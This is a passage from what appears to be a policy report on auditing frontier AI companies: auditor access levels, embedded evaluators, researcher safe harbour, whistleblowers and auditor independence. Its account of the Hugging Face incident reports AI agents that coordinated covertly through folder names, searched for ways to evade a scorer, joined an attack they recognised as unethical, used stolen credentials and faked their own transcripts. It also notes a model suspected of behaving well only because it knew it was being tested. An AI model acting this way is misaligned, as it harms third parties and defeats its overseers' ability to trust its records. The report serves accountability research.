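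A harder problem is deciding what result should stop a release. The classified benchmark identifies models with advanced hacking abilities, but a very capable model with excellent safeguards could be safer to release than a weaker one with none. Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

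- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools do not?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first two questions, because other models could do the same things and the technique was narrow. With shared scores, the company and the government would at least be arguing about the same facts. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a model comes off the market, and the companies that sell the models should not choose it alone. The decision also needs a standard for the model's own abilities. A developer whose model completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks has no published rule for predicting whether the government will object to the release.

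## What can auditors, academics and civil society check for themselves?

Anyone with an account can query a released model, but the developer usually decides whether outsiders get any further access. An auditor can catch a model misbehaving by querying it, but needs access to the model's internals or to information inside the company to find out why it misbehaved or whether the company already knew.

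### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company developed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

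Black-box tests easily miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor who holds 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples. If the model then explains how to make a toxin in more detail than the examples contained, it already had the knowledge, and its earlier refusals concealed this.

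Access to the weights might also have helped Apollo Research, which couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra behaved well in its tests only because the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo could have looked for the internal pattern that accompanies this suspicion, suppressed it, and rerun the tests. If Astra had then misbehaved more, Apollo would have known not to trust the first result.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the simpler method, black-box access, is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. The same test works on models with very different designs, and the developer risks less by allowing it. The paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But queries are enough for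 many purposes. For example, a hospital can measure how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common drug without access to the model's weights.

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | That a fault exists, and roughly how common it is | Rare faults, and what the model could do without its filters |
| Queries without filters, with the chain of thought | What the model can do, and some of its reasoning | Reasoning that the model did not write out |
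| The weights | Whether the model has hidden abilities, and which internal patterns affect an answer | How the company trained the model and uses it |
| Internal documents and test results | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews and access like an employee's | What staff know, and whether they follow the company's rules | Whatever the outsider has no time to look for |

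Companies have given METR several of these kinds of access. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later report on four companies, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

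An auditor who reports no serious problem after three days of queries provides little assurance, far less than one who has had free access to the company's files for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference clear. The levels range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

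### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI allowed an unusually deep outside investigation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

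The attack began during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs.

OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

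The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and could have passed the test by submitting them. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

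Some agents also learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, but the technique is a serious problem for auditors, who rely on transcripts to learn what an agent did.

The investigators learned this much because OpenAI kept giving them more data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. They could then test for gaps themselves by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI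 had left out the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have had no matching transcript. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

No one could have read all the transcripts in the time available. If a typical transcript had 2 million tokens, one person would need about 100 hours to read it and 65 working years to read 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack.

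These analysis agents made mistakes and were too charitable. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review that summary, suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because the other attackers had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have detected them.

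Other limits came from OpenAI. It chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They saw no messages from a period just before the attack and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened then. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good.

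So was the question of how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of that behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why they did it.

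OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement in drafting and editing. Their candour is reassuring, but investigators should not have to worry about whether a company will invite them back.

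One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong made the same comparison. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, or for the law to require this after serious incidents. METR has made a milder request, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training contributed.

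### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is already present when an accident happens, while an outsider who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct it from the evidence that is left. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI also pledged to accept embedded evaluators and endorsed "editorial independence".

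Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

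On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Can Anthropic stop publication? | Evaluator named |
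|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Yes, because it must approve the text | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No, but it can make redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has also named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, but was still working out the details in October.

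METR now has the right to say that a redaction looks unjustified, even if it can't reveal the redacted text. This is a clear improvement on the August report, from which Anthropic removed an entire incident without an outside opinion. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

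METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The exclusion of privileged information could matter most. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly so that they can keep the findings out of court. If Anthropic did this, METR could be denied the best account of what happened. Not seeing the architecture may also matter if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

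Another objection, from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, is that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people will miss a lot, but they can still deter misconduct if staff do not know in advance which files the six will open.

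METR (2026) lists two exercises, each lasting three weeks, in which its staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. A Redwood employee took part in the one at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by querying a released chatbot. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report.

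OpenAI seems to have moved more slowly on permanent arrangements. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSL.

The companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A temporary ban on working for a rival seems fair. Constant observation would do more harm, because few employees will criticise their company in front of a colleague who may report back. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

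Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and that most of its services accept only approved devices. But in August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably ask evaluators to meet the security standards it sets for its own staff.

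### Research without an invitation

Most academics and campaigners will never work inside Anthropic. They can test released products, but AI companies' terms of use may forbid the necessary experiments. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse is hard to distinguish from a user who wants it.

In 2024, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing, as Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing* summarises. They feared that companies would ban their accounts or sue them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would make a legal commitment not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend those people's accounts.

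A company gives up little by making the legal promise, since it could still sue anyone who stole data or caused damage. Protecting accounts is harder, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, but researchers without an institution might then find it harder to qualify.

Someone who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that many researchers do not report flaws, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Suppose a sentence added to a prompt gets past the safeguards of five companies' models. If the researcher tells only one company, the sentence still works on the other four, and the fix may alert attackers to it. A shared reporting channel could warn all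 five before anyone publishes the details. Software companies have used such channels for decades, but AI flaws can be harder to fix, because retraining a model to refuse one sentence may not stop it from responding to a slightly different one.

Permission to study a model is not much use to researchers who can't pay for the computing. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI gave them free. Few university groups could pay for that. They can download open models and study the weights, but a discovery about a small open model may not apply to GPT-6 Astra. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use, but the state has to fund the cluster first. It would help researchers run open models and train small ones, but would not give them access to closed models.

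### Employees who speak out

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half the signatories were anonymous, which suggests they did not feel safe giving their names.

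In October 2026, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI responded that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule to raise a real danger. Without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI punished dissent or carelessness. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, especially if they find the rules unclear.

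SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports made to the authorities or inside the company. An employee who instead goes to a journalist or posts on social media would have to rely on other laws. Like other forms of tiered disclosure, this can keep sensitive information from spreading, but the public may never hear about a danger that officials decide to ignore.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign described on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks them to do this and then to publish data on how well the policies work. It argues that such policies contain no trade secrets. The data would be more informative than the policies, since a company can have an excellent complaints procedure that employees are too afraid to use.

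### Who chooses the auditor?

An auditor with complete access is not much use if the company can pick a friendly one. In the earlier example, a developer with a strict auditor's approval had about an 82% chance of being careful. If every developer could instead try three equally strict auditors with independent errors and publish only a favourable result, almost all the careful developers would get an approval, but so would 49% of the careless ones, up from 20%. An approved developer would then have only about a 67% chance of being careful, even though no auditor had lowered its standards.

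METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies for its assessments, though it accepts free computing. Donors had promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Losing that access would remove most of an evaluator's reason to exist, which gives it a stronger incentive to soften its criticism than a fee would.

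Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they evaluate. In Hashim's newsletter, Celia Ford lists several academics who had recently left universities for the AI industry, including the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin. The median professor in philosophy, political science or economics in the United States earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the field, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Ford acknowledges that many employees of AI companies openly criticise their employers, but she expects some subjects to be off limits. These moves also leave fewer experts outside the companies to check their work.

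An opinion piece in Hot Air (2026) claims that the outside auditors are legally but not "functionally" separate from Anthropic, because of shared funding and friendships in the effective altruism movement, which has paid for much of the research on AI safety. The piece relies heavily on innuendo about people's private lives, but people who share friends, donors and beliefs may well make the same mistakes, even if they are honest. METR's criticism of the employee survey in Anthropic's February report is some evidence that METR does not simply protect the company. Choosing a commercial auditor instead would not remove the problem, since consulting firms may want other business from the companies they audit.

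A better remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditing AI companies is harder than measuring factory pollution, and there are far fewer qualified auditors, but a government could similarly pay for the audits from a common levy.

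More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. These conditions would help evaluators resist pressure, but a company could still choose an evaluator it expected to be lenient.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which his office called the country's first standards for independent AI audits, as Ramos reports. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the bill requires them to have appropriate expertise. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. As it stood in March, the bill also prohibited conflicts of interest and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct,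 according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

A register makes an auditor's bad record easier to discover, and the threat of removal could give auditors a reason to refuse a company's demands. But SB 813's framework is voluntary, so developers can ignore it. It may have more effect alongside Illinois's compulsory audits, if companies look for auditors that California has recognised. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the White House accord's deadline for six companies to hire external auditors, so those companies will have to choose before California has recognised any auditors.
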